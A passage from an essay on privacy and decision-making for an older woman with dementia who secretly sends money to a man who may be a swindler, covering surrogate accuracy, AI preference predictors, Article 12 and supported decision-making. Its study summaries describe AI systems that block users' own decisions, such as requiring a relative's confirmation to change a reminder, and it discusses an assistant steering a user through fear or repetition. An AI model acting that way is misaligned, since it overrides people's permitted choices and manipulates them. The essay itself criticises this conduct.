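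Suppose Ruth has always kept her love affairs from her family and given money away freely. She now sends the man $100 a month, which she can afford. A guardian using substituted judgment would probably let her continue the payments and keep the relationship secret. Someone applying the English checklist would have to consider the same history, but might give more weight to the chance that the man is a swindler who is starting with small payments. If he asked for $20,000, both standards would probably lead to the same result. Some laws combine the two standards. The Uniform Probate Code, a model law for US states, instructed guardians to consider the person's own wishes and values but always act in their best interest. Frolik and Whitton argue that this instruction failed in practice to promote self-determination.

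Substituted judgment is difficult to apply to people who have never been able to make the kind of decision at stake. A man with a severe intellectual disability may tell an assistant about a new friend and not want his parents to know. Nobody can reconstruct the competent decision he would have made, because he has never made one like it. The usual answer is to apply the best interests standard, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that needn't mean asking what a generic reasonable person would want. He may care about this friendship more than anything else in his week. His attachment wouldn't be decisive, since he might value something that would ruin everything else he values, but nobody can judge his interests properly without considering it.

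### How well do relatives predict what someone wants?

Substituted judgment assumes that somebody can tell what the person would have chosen. Hospitals usually ask the family. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations where they couldn't decide, and their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, tried to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs and 19,526 paired responses, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't help.

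These studies were about medical crises, which limits what they can show about Ruth. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain life (Shalowitz et al., 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). In one, patients had to say whether they would want doctors to try to revive them after months in a coma. A daughter who can't predict her mother's answer to that might still predict how she would feel about a secret romance, or she may be worse at it, since Ruth has presumably never discussed one with her. Here the daughter is also predicting whether her mother would want her to be told, and she has her own reasons to want to be told.

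Results for dementia look similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that included scenarios with cognitive impairment, reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. The same review includes two small studies from the 1990s in which surrogates were more accurate after discussing the patient's preferences or hearing the patient talk about their values. Conversation may therefore sometimes help, but *I Wish I Knew*, a more recent study of older couples' knowledge of each other's wishes, cites research in which planning ahead did not predict accuracy. Instead, the conversations seem to make surrogates less likely to answer that they don't know.

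Some of the errors probably come from surrogates' own preferences. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set their own aside.

Shalowitz and colleagues also tried replacing the family's prediction with a crude rule that took no account of who the patient was. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that they would end up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. On average, relatives who had often known the patient for decades predicted no better than a rule based on what most Americans want.

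### Can AI predict it better?

If a simple rule can match the family's accuracy, a model trained on more data might exceed it. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, tested this with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. They trained three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added details of the person's own preferences. All three predicted the answer better than the people's partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. Even the best model was wrong about three times in ten, and resuscitation is a much more standard question than any about Ruth and the man.

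Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend fine-tuning a language model on material by or about one patient, possibly including emails and social media posts, to create a "digital psychological twin" that others could consult when the patient can't decide. They have not finished and tested a prototype, but they cite a study in which a model given people's interviews predicted their answers to a wide range of questions with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently the people answered two weeks apart.

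An assistant that talks with Ruth every day has much of the information such a model would need. It could estimate whether the Ruth of two years ago would have wanted her daughter to know. But nobody can check that estimate once Ruth can no longer decide. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects every method of predicting what someone would have wanted, including asking the family. Researchers can compare predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity, and hope the predictions are as accurate for people who have lost it.

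Accurately predicting what someone would want is not the same as having their consent. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) draws on Buchanan and Brock's argument that an advance directive is an act, not just evidence of what someone prefers. If Ruth writes that the assistant should tell her daughter about large payments to strangers, she has authorised it to do so. But if the assistant only infers from her chats that she would probably like her daughter to know, a company that acted on that inference would be giving itself permission in Ruth's name, even if such inferences were right 95% of the time.

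A simulated Ruth may also be unnecessary. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if someone's digital records contain real evidence of what they want, people can look at that evidence directly, and if the records don't, the model will produce plausible answers based at best on what similar people want. Suppose Ruth once told the assistant that her sister had lost her savings to a swindler and that she was furious nobody had told the family. Whoever is deciding for Ruth would learn more from reading that remark in context than from asking a model to impersonate her. Marchegiani's argument is slightly too simple, because a model might find a pattern across hundreds of small remarks that no person would have time to read. But the model can then be used to pick out those remarks, so that whoever is deciding can read them directly.

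Using the records has risks too. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often underdocument the preferences of marginalised patients, so a model trained on them may predict those patients' wishes least accurately. According to the paper, models built on one patient's own data should do much better. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an Italian medical ethics committee's warning that recorded conversations don't automatically count as expressed wishes. Ruth may have been joking, or annoyed with her sister. The framework also says that inferred preferences must not replace the current account of a patient who can take part, as Ruth can.

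Surrogates seem open to patient preference predictors as long as the predictors don't replace them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests. If surrogates in general think this way, some of them are not attempting substituted judgment.

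### Margo

Better prediction would not help if what the person wanted earlier conflicts with what she wants now. This happens fairly often even without dementia. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict.

The standard example in philosophy is Margo, from *Life's Dominion* (1993) by the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Margo has dementia, and *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* describes her as "carefree, always cheerful". Dworkin supposes that before her illness she signed a directive refusing treatment that would prolong her life once she had dementia. If she now gets pneumonia and antibiotics would save her, should her doctors give them to her?

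Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, such as enjoying music or avoiding boredom, from critical interests, which concern whether the things a person values come about, even if the person never experiences them. A parent has a critical interest in their child's success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cared about his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin argued that Margo's earlier interest in not ending her life with dementia is likewise still hers, and still her most important interest, although she no longer understands it.

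He also argued from autonomy, by which he meant the ability to act on preferences and convictions that are truly one's own. Margo has lost this ability, so in his view respecting her autonomy means respecting the choices she made when she had it.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future. Margo is content now, and on this view her doctors can no longer do anything for the woman who signed the form. Dresser added that dementia may change someone's psychology so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed, in which case the directive is one person's instruction about how to treat another. Dworkin could answer the first point with the sailor's boat, since caring for it now does seem to be something we can do for the sailor. But the boat has no interests of its own, and few people would put the sailor's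 wishes first if keeping it in good condition made a living person miserable.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska disputed Dworkin's claim that people with dementia can no longer generate critical interests. She distinguished having values from being able to act on them, two abilities that Dworkin's definition of autonomy combined. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family or about helping others, but be too confused to work out what to do about it. Dworkin would say she can't govern herself, so her earlier wishes take precedence. Jaworska argued that the person's current values have authority, and that the surrogate's job includes helping her act on them.

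This seems right about many people with dementia. Hawkins notes in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* that a person may retain the capacity to value even if she no longer forms new values. Seana Shiffrin, another of Dworkin's critics, set a lower bar. She thought that anyone who can make choices and control their experience through them has a will that deserves protection. Dworkin's defenders reply that choosing between two desserts isn't as morally important as acting on a conviction.

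### If Ruth once wanted her daughter told everything

Suppose Ruth wrote in the assistant's settings before her diagnosis, "Tell my daughter everything," but now wants privacy. She did not say that the instruction should stand even if she later objected, so it is not a self-binding directive.

Dworkin probably would not follow Ruth's earlier instruction as she is now, though his readers might expect him to. He accepted that a person's earlier wishes gain authority only when she has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not when she has lost the capacity for one complex decision. Ruth runs her own home and can explain what she is afraid of, so she plainly still has some capacity for autonomy. If her dementia became severe, Dworkin's argument would support telling her daughter, provided the instruction expressed something Ruth cared about, such as never letting a stranger take what she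 had saved for her grandchildren. If she typed it only to get through the settings quickly, there is hardly any critical interest to honour.

Under Dresser's approach, the decision would depend on how telling the daughter would affect Ruth from now on. This could differ from what Ruth says she wants, because she has an interest in keeping her home as well as in not being humiliated. If the daughter's help were the only way to stop ruinous payments, Dresser's reasoning could favour telling the daughter, regardless of the old instruction. If the bank could stop the payments, telling the daughter would do Ruth little good and might make her miserable.

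On Jaworska's account, someone needs to find out why Ruth wants privacy. She may have run her own affairs since she was widowed and hate the thought of anyone managing her. That value should count now even if she can't work out how to protect both her independence and her savings, and the people helping her should look for a way to do both. But Ruth may still value her daughter's company above everything and be hiding the man only because he told her to. In that case, her own values might favour telling her daughter, despite what she says. Jaworska's view fits Ruth best of the three, but it gives a lot of power to whoever interprets her values. An operator that wants to send an alert could too easily conclude that her request for privacy wasn't really hers.

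The two legal standards don't make the earlier instruction decisive either. The English checklist includes present wishes as well as past ones, and the Washington statute directs guardians to "previous or current" preferences. Under both, what Ruth wrote would be important evidence. But it is weaker evidence than the word "everything" suggests, because people who write that about their hospital appointments and phone bills are seldom thinking of a future romance.

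### Incapacity is not permission to tell the family

If Ruth can decide neither about the payments nor about who should know of them, somebody else must choose for her. That person may tell Ruth's daughter only if it would do Ruth some good or is what Ruth would have chosen.

The daughter's peace of mind can count, but mainly because Ruth cares about it. According to the official notes on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, people with capacity often consider emotional bonds or family obligations when deciding how to spend their money. If Ruth has always hated to worry her daughter, that might be a reason to tell the daughter before things get worse, or a reason not to tell her at all.

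The daughter also has no general right to know just because she is a caregiver. Section 4 gives her only a chance to be heard about her mother's interests, where appropriate. US law can be narrow about what even a guardian must report. Washington's statute on guardians' duties requires the guardian to notify certain people, identified by law or by the court, when the adult moves home for more than 14 days, enters hospital with a life-threatening condition, spends more than 24 hours in emergency care or under observation, or dies. A guardian may have good reason to tell relatives other things, but the duty to report these events does not give relatives a right to hear about a romance.

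Legal authority can be limited to certain matters. If a court appointed the daughter to make only medical decisions, she would have no authority over Ruth's bank account. If Ruth had signed a power of attorney naming an old friend to handle her finances, the friend would be the obvious person to contact about them. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Special limitations on guardian's power*, the decisions of an agent the adult chose this way take precedence even over a guardian's, unless a court orders otherwise. An assistant that contacted the daughter first because she was listed as next of kin would bypass the person Ruth chose.

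Telling the daughter will sometimes still be justified. Suppose Ruth lacks capacity for both decisions, has given nobody power of attorney, and will lose her home next month unless someone sorts out the arrears. The bank has not acted, and the daughter is the only person who can help in time. On either standard, the case for telling her would be strong, even if Ruth objects. The daughter would need to know about the rent and the size of the payments, but she would not need to see the love letters.

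## Can an assistant support a decision instead of reporting it?

Under best interests and substituted judgment, somebody finds that Ruth can't make a decision, and somebody else then makes it for her. Many disability-rights advocates object to both steps and think Ruth should make the decision herself, with whatever help she needs. If they are right, the assistant should focus less on whom to tell about the man and more on helping Ruth think about him.

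### Article 12

The advocates rely on Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. It gives people with disabilities legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else and obliges governments to provide the support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and to act on them in ways the law recognises, for example by taking out a loan or selling a house. It is separate from decision-making capacity, which is a person's skill at making decisions.

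*General comment No. 1* (2014) sets out how the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, interprets Article 12. The Committee holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity, which rules out the test in the Mental Capacity Act. It objects that assessors apply such tests in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, and that they claim to see into people's minds and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

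The Committee also wants governments to abolish guardianship and every other form of substitute decision-making, and it considers support schemes that run alongside guardianship an insufficient reform. It would replace the best interests standard with one based on the person's will and preferences. If nobody can establish what the person wants after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

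Ruth has said what she wants, so on this view her score on a capacity test is irrelevant and an alert to her daughter would override her. The best interpretation standard would matter if a severe stroke left her unable to communicate. Her supporters would then look at what she had said and valued, much as a guardian using substituted judgment would. The two standards differ more while Ruth can still talk, because substituted judgment lets a guardian set aside what she says today in favour of what a more capable Ruth would have said, and the Committee does not allow that.

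The Committee wants people protected from undue influence, which it recognises by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation between a person and their supporter. But any protection must respect the person's right "to take risks and make mistakes". If the man in Ruth's case is a fraud, she needs protection from his deception. The Committee does not explain how to protect her without overruling her if she has had every kind of help and still believes him.

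The treaty applies to AI companies only through governments, which must stop private parties from interfering with people's legal capacity. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, notes that the vast majority of UN members have ratified the treaty but the United States has not. Some countries that did ratify, including Australia and Canada, declared that they read it as allowing substitute decision-making in some circumstances. The Committee still opposes the practice. In 2025 it advised North Korea to abolish guardianship and "all forms of substituted decision-making", according to a compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025).

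### The case for keeping some substitute decisions

*Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues, 2015) argued that the Committee had endangered some of the people it meant to protect. If everyone has full legal capacity whatever their mental state, nobody may treat a patient against their will, decide on their behalf, or send them to hospital instead of prison because of how ill they were when they broke the law. Freeman and colleagues thought this threatened other rights, including health, liberty and life. For example, a man with acute psychosis might refuse treatment because he believes his doctors are poisoning him. If they must accept his refusal, he may die or be jailed. Freeman and colleagues also feared that stigma might increase.

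The Committee's defenders can reply that states have long found reasons to deny legal capacity to groups they thought unfit for it, including married women. The Committee also says that forced treatment doesn't work, and cites the trauma that patients report. Many psychiatrists dispute the claim about effectiveness, but the trauma is a real harm even when treatment helps. For people who can't express any wishes, defenders point to the best interpretation standard. This answer is weaker, because a relative who interprets an unconscious man's wishes and then consents to his surgery has made the decision for him, even if the law calls it something else.

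Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, wants the law to give a person's will and preferences more weight and to provide more support, but she denies that states can or should abolish all substitute decision-making. This seems right, because someone with advanced dementia who can't follow a question about money still needs the rent paid, and somebody else will decide how to pay it. It is better to admit this, because others can then ask whoever decides for their reasons.

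Both sides still agree about much of Ruth's case. She can talk, she has time, and nobody has yet tried to help her decide. Both the Committee and the Mental Capacity Act put that help first, so the dispute affects Ruth only if that help fails.

### When will and preference conflict

The Committee uses "will and preferences" as a single phrase, but the psychiatrist George Szmukler separates the two. A preference is what someone wants now, while their will is their deeper, more stable values and commitments. The two usually agree. When they conflict, Szmukler argues that the will should generally come first. This could justify treating the man with psychosis if he has always valued his health and is now refusing because of a delusion.

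Suppose Ruth has insisted all her life on paying her own way. She now prefers to send money to the man, but if this leaves her dependent on her daughter, it defeats the independence she has cared about much longer. Szmukler's distinction between will and preference gives a reason to hold the payment. It doesn't automatically give a reason to tell the daughter, because Ruth's will to stay independent may also be why she wants her daughter kept out of it.

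Anyone who wants to overrule Ruth could easily abuse this distinction, as they could Jaworska's view. *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* also warns against confusing the best interpretation of someone with the true one, partly because interpreting people can change them. If everyone around Ruth keeps telling her that she has always been careful with money, she may become more careful, and the interpretation will then be accurate because they imposed it. This influence can be supportive or abusive. The paper proposes holding interpreters to both the facts about the person and the other rights in the Convention. Privacy is one of those rights, so an operator that decided Ruth would "really" want her daughter to know would still have to justify disregarding her privacy.

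### How a supported decision-making agreement works

In supported decision-making, the person decides with help from supporters they chose. People have always done this informally, but a written agreement can now give the supporter a recognised role with banks, doctors and others. The Texas Legislature's *Supported Decision-Making Agreement Act* (2015) was the first such law in the United States.

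Suppose Ruth lives in Texas and chooses her old friend Joan as her supporter. Any adult who agrees can be a supporter. Both must sign voluntarily, in front of a notary or at least two witnesses. On the standard form, Ruth marks yes or no for three areas: food, clothing and shelter; physical health; and financial affairs. Joan may then help her obtain information, understand her options and tell other people what she has decided, but may not decide for her.

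Joan may help Ruth obtain information only if it is relevant to a decision that the agreement covers. If Ruth marked only finances, they could go through her bank statements together, but the agreement would not cover her medical file. The man's messages are less clear-cut. Most are about love, but some probably bear on whether he is honest, which matters a great deal to the decision about paying him. Joan must also keep confidential any personal information she helps to obtain. Passing it to the daughter without Ruth's authority would break one of the main rules of the arrangement.

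The Act requires supporters to act in good faith, stay within the authority Ruth gave them, be loyal, put aside their own interests and avoid conflicts of interest. Either Ruth or Joan can end the agreement. It also ends on a date they set, when a court-appointed guardian takes over, or if the state finds that Joan has abused, neglected or exploited Ruth. Anyone who knows about the agreement and has cause to suspect such mistreatment by Joan must report it to the state. This duty covers Joan's conduct, not unwise choices that Ruth makes herself.

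Texas adopted only part of the Committee's programme. The Act is for adults who need help with decisions but whom the law does not consider incapacitated for guardianship purposes. That may well include Ruth now, but would probably exclude her if her dementia became severe. The Committee wants support to be available no matter how much a person needs.

Other states have followed, and at least 24 states and the District of Columbia now have comprehensive laws on these agreements, according to *State Supported Decision-Making Laws and Court Decisions* (last updated April 2026). At least 40 states and the District mention supported decision-making in their laws, and at least 18 require courts or people seeking guardianship to consider it as a less restrictive option. Kansas joined the 24 when its governor signed a law on 7 April 2026, according to *Kansas Establishes Supported Decision-Making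 Agreements For Adults With Disabilities* (OPEN MINDS, 2026). The Massachusetts bill *An Act relative to supported decision-making agreements for certain adults* (2025) was still before the Legislature in August.

An agreement can also leave someone less protected. Kohn has argued that some of these laws may not benefit the people they are meant for. Only a few states, including Texas, hold supporters to fiduciary duties, which require them to put the other person's interests first. North Dakota protects supporters from negligence claims by the person they support. Some states restrict how the person can revoke the agreement, so that a bank knows when it can still rely on it. Ruth could already ask Joan for advice without such a law. The practical benefit is that the law gives a bank clerk who might otherwise have refused a legal reason to let Joan join the conversation.

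### Does supported decision-making work?

Pilot schemes have generally reported good results. Evaluators of small projects in South Australia and Massachusetts said that participants, many of them with intellectual disabilities, became more confident about making decisions and felt more in control of their lives. These benefits matter, but the evidence for them is weak. Participants and supporters had volunteered, so they probably already got on well, and neither project had a comparison group of similar people with guardians or no formal arrangement. The pilots therefore can't show whether agreements reduce exploitation or lead to decisions that people are happier with a year later.

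The results may also not carry over to dementia. A young man with an intellectual disability may get better at decisions with practice, and the Committee expects good support to build a person's skills so that they need less help. Ruth will probably need more support over time. An agreement that suits her in March may no longer work by December, and the friend she chose may be 80 herself. The poor quality of the trials is no reason to object to helping Ruth decide, since she loses little if the help doesn't work. But the evidence is too weak to assume that support will replace every other kind of protection.

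### Could an AI be a supporter?

In Texas, an assistant could not be a supporter under the Act, which defines a supporter as an adult, meaning an individual aged at least 18 or a minor whom the law treats as an adult. This excludes both the software and the company that runs it. But the Committee uses "support" much more broadly, to include informal help and even a bank's duty to provide information in an understandable form. An assistant that explains a letter to Ruth in short sentences already gives this kind of support.

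The duties of a human supporter, including loyalty, are still a useful standard for the assistant. But a company that earns more when Ruth talks longer has a reason to keep her talking, and one that fears a lawsuit has a reason to alert her daughter too readily. Human supporters have conflicts too. Ruth's daughter, for example, may inherit whatever Ruth doesn't spend. States haven't solved this problem for human supporters. A law from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) includes protection against supporters' financial and ethical conflicts of interest among the subjects for a working group to study.

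Joan would get access to information one decision at a time, but the assistant already has months of Ruth's conversations when it starts to help. To come close to the Texas rule, the operator would have to ensure that what Ruth says about the man is used only to help her make decisions about him. That would rule out using it for advertising or in a weekly summary for the family.

Ruth can also dismiss Joan in one sentence. The Committee insists on a right to refuse support or end it at any time, and Ruth should be able to say "I don't want to talk about this with you" without losing her appointment reminders or having to find a settings page.

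Oversight is more difficult. The Committee wants outsiders to be able to challenge a supporter who isn't acting on the person's will and preferences. To challenge an assistant, someone would have to read what it told Ruth in conversations she wants kept private. She might let Joan see them, or an independent advocate who doesn't know the family. If she lets nobody see them, the company is effectively the only one checking its own assistant.

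An assistant has some advantages over Joan. It is available at eleven at night, when the man may be asking for money, and it doesn't get impatient when Ruth asks the same thing for the fifth time. The Committee requires states to create support for isolated people, who may have no one like Joan, and an assistant might be the quickest way to provide some of it. But it would be better for Ruth to use the assistant with Joan, because Joan can come to the house, ring the bank with her and notice that the fridge is empty.

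### Helping Ruth with the payment

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant at nine in the evening that the man needs $2,000 by tomorrow for a hospital bill. She wants help sending it.

The assistant should tell Ruth the most important thing first, in a form she can take in when she is tired. Online swindlers often ask for money before they have met someone and say that it is urgent. The assistant doesn't know whether this man is a swindler. It suggests, making clear that this is only a suggestion, that she leave the payment until the morning, when she usually finds these things easier. It also offers to write a note to remind her why she waited. Ruth might agree to wait because a genuine friend would still need help at ten o'clock, but she might also refuse.

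If Ruth waits, the assistant can go through the signs of a scam with her in the morning, one at a time. Has she ever met him? Has a planned visit or video call fallen through? Has he asked her to keep the money secret? It lets her answer after each question because she knows things the assistant doesn't. She may say that he has never mentioned secrecy and that she is the one who wants it. The assistant should then drop that sign instead of repeating it from a standard list.

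The assistant can then set out Ruth's options: send all the money, send less, wait until they have spoken on video, or send nothing. For each option, it should describe a consequence she can picture. Telling her "You would have $600 left until the first of the month" is more useful than warning her about financial vulnerability.

Later that day, the assistant asks her what she has decided and why, without supplying the answer. She may have forgotten the details but still know that she is waiting for a video call, which is enough for the moment. If she has forgotten the earlier payments, the assistant can show her the list again. With her agreement, it can also have the note appear when she next starts a transfer, since she may have forgotten the morning's explanation by the time he writes again.

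At some point the assistant should ask Ruth whether there is anyone she would trust to talk this over with. The question should be open, because "Shall I tell your daughter?" starts with the one person she has ruled out. If Ruth names Joan, the assistant can help her write a message, which Ruth reads and sends herself. She might even choose her daughter if the message is only about money. If she can't think of anyone, the assistant can suggest her bank's fraud team or a helpline, since she may find it less embarrassing to describe the romance to a stranger.

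All of this lets Ruth decide whether to share her secret. That is its main advantage over an alert, and it justifies considerable effort and some delay. She may understand the danger and still send the man $2,000. The support will have worked even then, because it was meant to help her decide.

Support has not worked if Ruth repeatedly agrees in the morning that the man looks like a swindler, then pays him that evening as though nobody had mentioned it. A note at the moment of payment might help, or a delay that she asks her bank to set up. If neither does, more explanation probably won't either, and someone has to address the question the Committee leaves open.

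### The August 2026 study

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may help show how someone like Ruth would find all these questions. It covers 45 people aged 60 and over with diagnosed cognitive impairment who had used systems that included generative AI. These were mostly apps for managing health and assistants that answered medical questions, though 12 people used AI companions. Doctors had classed the impairment as mild in 22 cases, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of the 45 for 35 to 55 minutes each. For the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment, they interviewed a caregiver. Six or seven of these caregivers were physicians (the paper gives both figures).

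The researchers sorted the features people described into five types, of which they class only one as enabling. It consists of questions, hints and small steps that keep the user thinking. When one man couldn't find his medicine, the app didn't guess where it was but asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. The other four types are protective:

- limits on what the AI will tell the user;
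- the involvement of relatives or doctors at important points;
- limits on long conversations and emotional closeness;
- warnings, disclosures and permission settings, which caregivers often control.

Some of the protective features resemble the alerts and blocks in Ruth's case. Certain health apps could send abnormal readings directly to caregivers. One system would not let a 60-year-old man with mild impairment change the time of a reminder until a second person confirmed the change by face recognition. Another told a man that he shouldn't decide by himself and should show its answer to his daughter. He handed her the phone, and she told him what to do.

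Almost everyone with mild impairment described some conflict between such features and their independence. One man, whose system kept telling him to consult his family about things he could decide himself, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A woman who was warned to leave a matter to her relatives stopped, though she didn't fully understand the warning. A company might count that as a success because she didn't take the risky action, but she had only obeyed. Another participant, told that a system was recording him, said he didn't dare to tell it everything. Ruth might likewise tell the assistant less about the man if she learned that it could message her daughter.

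The enabling features also caused trouble. The man who couldn't change his reminder complained that the system kept asking questions when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it. Five questions may help Ruth reason on a good day but be unbearable on a bad one, so the assistant should offer to stop or give her the short version.

These complaints almost disappeared from the accounts of people with severe impairment. The researchers sensibly don't treat this as proof that the protective features suited them. Caregivers may have handled the difficult steps, or the users may have adjusted their expectations or lost the ability to notice or object to a restriction. One caregiver reported that a woman "just does whatever she's told". But a feature that insults one user can help another. A man with moderate impairment said that limited information, which would once have made him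 angry, was now "just right for me".

The study is small and relies on people's recollections, collected only once. Participants came through health centres and hospitals, so they may be unusually used to medical supervision. Nobody measured whether any feature prevented harm, and the systems dealt mainly with health, so the study can't show whether requiring the family to confirm large payments would save Ruth's money. It does give good reason to think that people at her stage notice such rules and many resent them.

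For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family caregivers in Germany about a tracking bracelet, an emotion-recognition system and a device that helps people dress. Interviewees had similarly mixed views. They thought such technologies could increase independence but worried about losing privacy and being patronised.

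Meng and colleagues recommend adjusting protection to the user, for instance by relaxing oversight for people who consistently show good judgement in smaller matters. That could let Ruth change her own reminders without anyone's approval, but it requires the system to judge how capable she is, which it may do badly. It would be safer, at least to begin with, to follow their other suggestion and let users say how they want caregivers involved and which decisions they regard as their own.

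### When help becomes steering

The assistant can push Ruth at each step, because it chooses which sign of fraud to mention first, which options to list and when to raise the subject. Even advising her to wait until morning could push her. She may reason better then, but more time will also have passed since the man's last message, and she will be more likely to agree with the assistant.

Influence isn't wrong in itself. Joan would surely tell Ruth that the whole thing sounds like a swindle, and she would be a poor friend if she kept quiet. But Ruth has known Joan for decades and can allow for her prejudices about men. Ruth doesn't know the assistant well enough to do the same, and it may have learned from months of conversation exactly which arguments move her.

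Her memory makes this worse. If the assistant repeats its warning every morning, Ruth may hear each one as the first, while the assistant has a record of them all. Suppose she says on ten mornings that she wants to keep paying and on the eleventh that she'll stop. If the assistant then treats the matter as closed, it has kept asking until she agreed with its warning. It should tell her that she has already considered this several times, and what she decided. It should raise the subject again only if she asks or something changes, such as a request for a much larger sum.

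The Committee's signs of undue influence apply to the assistant as well as to the man. Telling Ruth that she will lose her home, when the payment would leave her with plenty of savings, uses fear. Hinting that her daughter will find out anyway can work as a threat. And if the assistant gets Ruth's permission by asking every day whom she trusts until she names her daughter, she has not given it freely.

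One way to check whether the assistant is steering Ruth is to imagine that she had made the opposite choice. If she decided not to pay, would it also ask her to explain why, suggest sleeping on it and check again the next day? The assistant can justifiably take more care over a payment than a refusal, because she can pay tomorrow if she refuses today but probably can't get the money back once she has sent it. Even so, it shouldn't leave out facts in the man's favour, such as a video call that went well.

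If the operator trains or rewards the assistant according to how many suspicious payments it prevents, the assistant will tend to use whatever prevents them, including pressure. Meng and colleagues propose measuring instead whether users understand what the AI tells them, whether they ever challenge or change its suggestions, and whether they feel in control. By those measures, it is better for Ruth to be able to explain the risk and send $100 anyway than to send nothing because a warning frightened her.

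Ruth should also be able to turn the warnings off. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that many older adults preferred agents that act only when asked, and that people who liked unprompted reminders still insisted on being able to disable them. But an assistant that never spoke first would be no use to someone who doesn't suspect a scam. So it should warn Ruth once, plainly, without being asked, and then let her decide whether to hear more.

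## When do doctors, therapists and banks tell someone else?

Even with good support, Ruth may go on paying a man who looks more and more like a swindler. Several professions regularly hear secrets like hers and have written rules about when to pass them on. Suppose she tells her doctor, her therapist and her broker about the man, and asks each to keep it from her daughter. What they may do depends on where she lives, whether she has capacity and, often, whether the danger is to her body or her money.

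### When a patient with capacity refuses

The General Medical Council regulates doctors in the UK. Under its guidance, *Disclosures for the protection of patients and others*, a doctor should usually ask a patient before sharing information with someone else to protect her. If a patient with capacity refuses, the doctor should explore her reasons, and may encourage her to agree and warn her of the risks. After that, the doctor should "usually abide by" her refusal, even if it leaves her, but nobody else, at risk of death or serious harm. The doctor should still offer information and support, partly because people who refuse help at first may accept it later.

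So if Ruth has capacity, her doctor would keep quiet about the man but could suggest that she speak to her bank's fraud team. The guidance treats confidential care as good for both society and the patient, because it encourages people to seek advice. Before any disclosure in the public interest, doctors must consider whether it would put the patient off treatment or damage trust in the profession. A doctor who phones Ruth's daughter may save some of Ruth's money, but other patients who hear about the call may decide to say less.

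When a patient's refusal endangers only the patient, a doctor may disclose only in very exceptional circumstances, to prevent a serious crime such as murder, manslaughter or serious assault. The doctor needs clear evidence of an imminent risk of serious harm and must have no less intrusive way to prevent it. MDDUS's *Clearer guidance for doctors on confidentiality* dates this version of the guidance to April 2017. The regulator calls the law on this uncertain and advises doctors to get legal advice first. Cave, in *Disclosure of Confidential Information to Protect the Patient*, also describes the law as vague and notes that professional guidelines differ. The public interest defence exists to protect third parties, so using it to protect a competent patient from her own decision comes close to hard paternalism.

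Fraud fits this exception badly, because the exception's examples are all violent. NHS guidance cited by the General Medical Council lists substantial financial loss among serious crimes, but it treats smaller frauds as usually not serious enough to justify disclosure without consent. Ruth's doctor might have a better argument if the man were also defrauding other people and might seriously harm them. But that would be a reason to tell the police rather than Ruth's daughter, who can't help his other victims.

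Ruth's daughter may also phone the doctor, worried about her mother's memory. Under the General Medical Council's *Confidentiality*, the doctor shouldn't refuse to listen on grounds of confidentiality, since the daughter may know something useful. But the doctor should make clear that Ruth may need to hear what her daughter said, and should take care not to confirm or deny the daughter's suspicions about Ruth's health. When the daughter asks on a Sunday about payments, an assistant could likewise listen to what she has noticed without revealing anything, as long as it told her that Ruth might learn of the conversation.

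### The US health privacy rule

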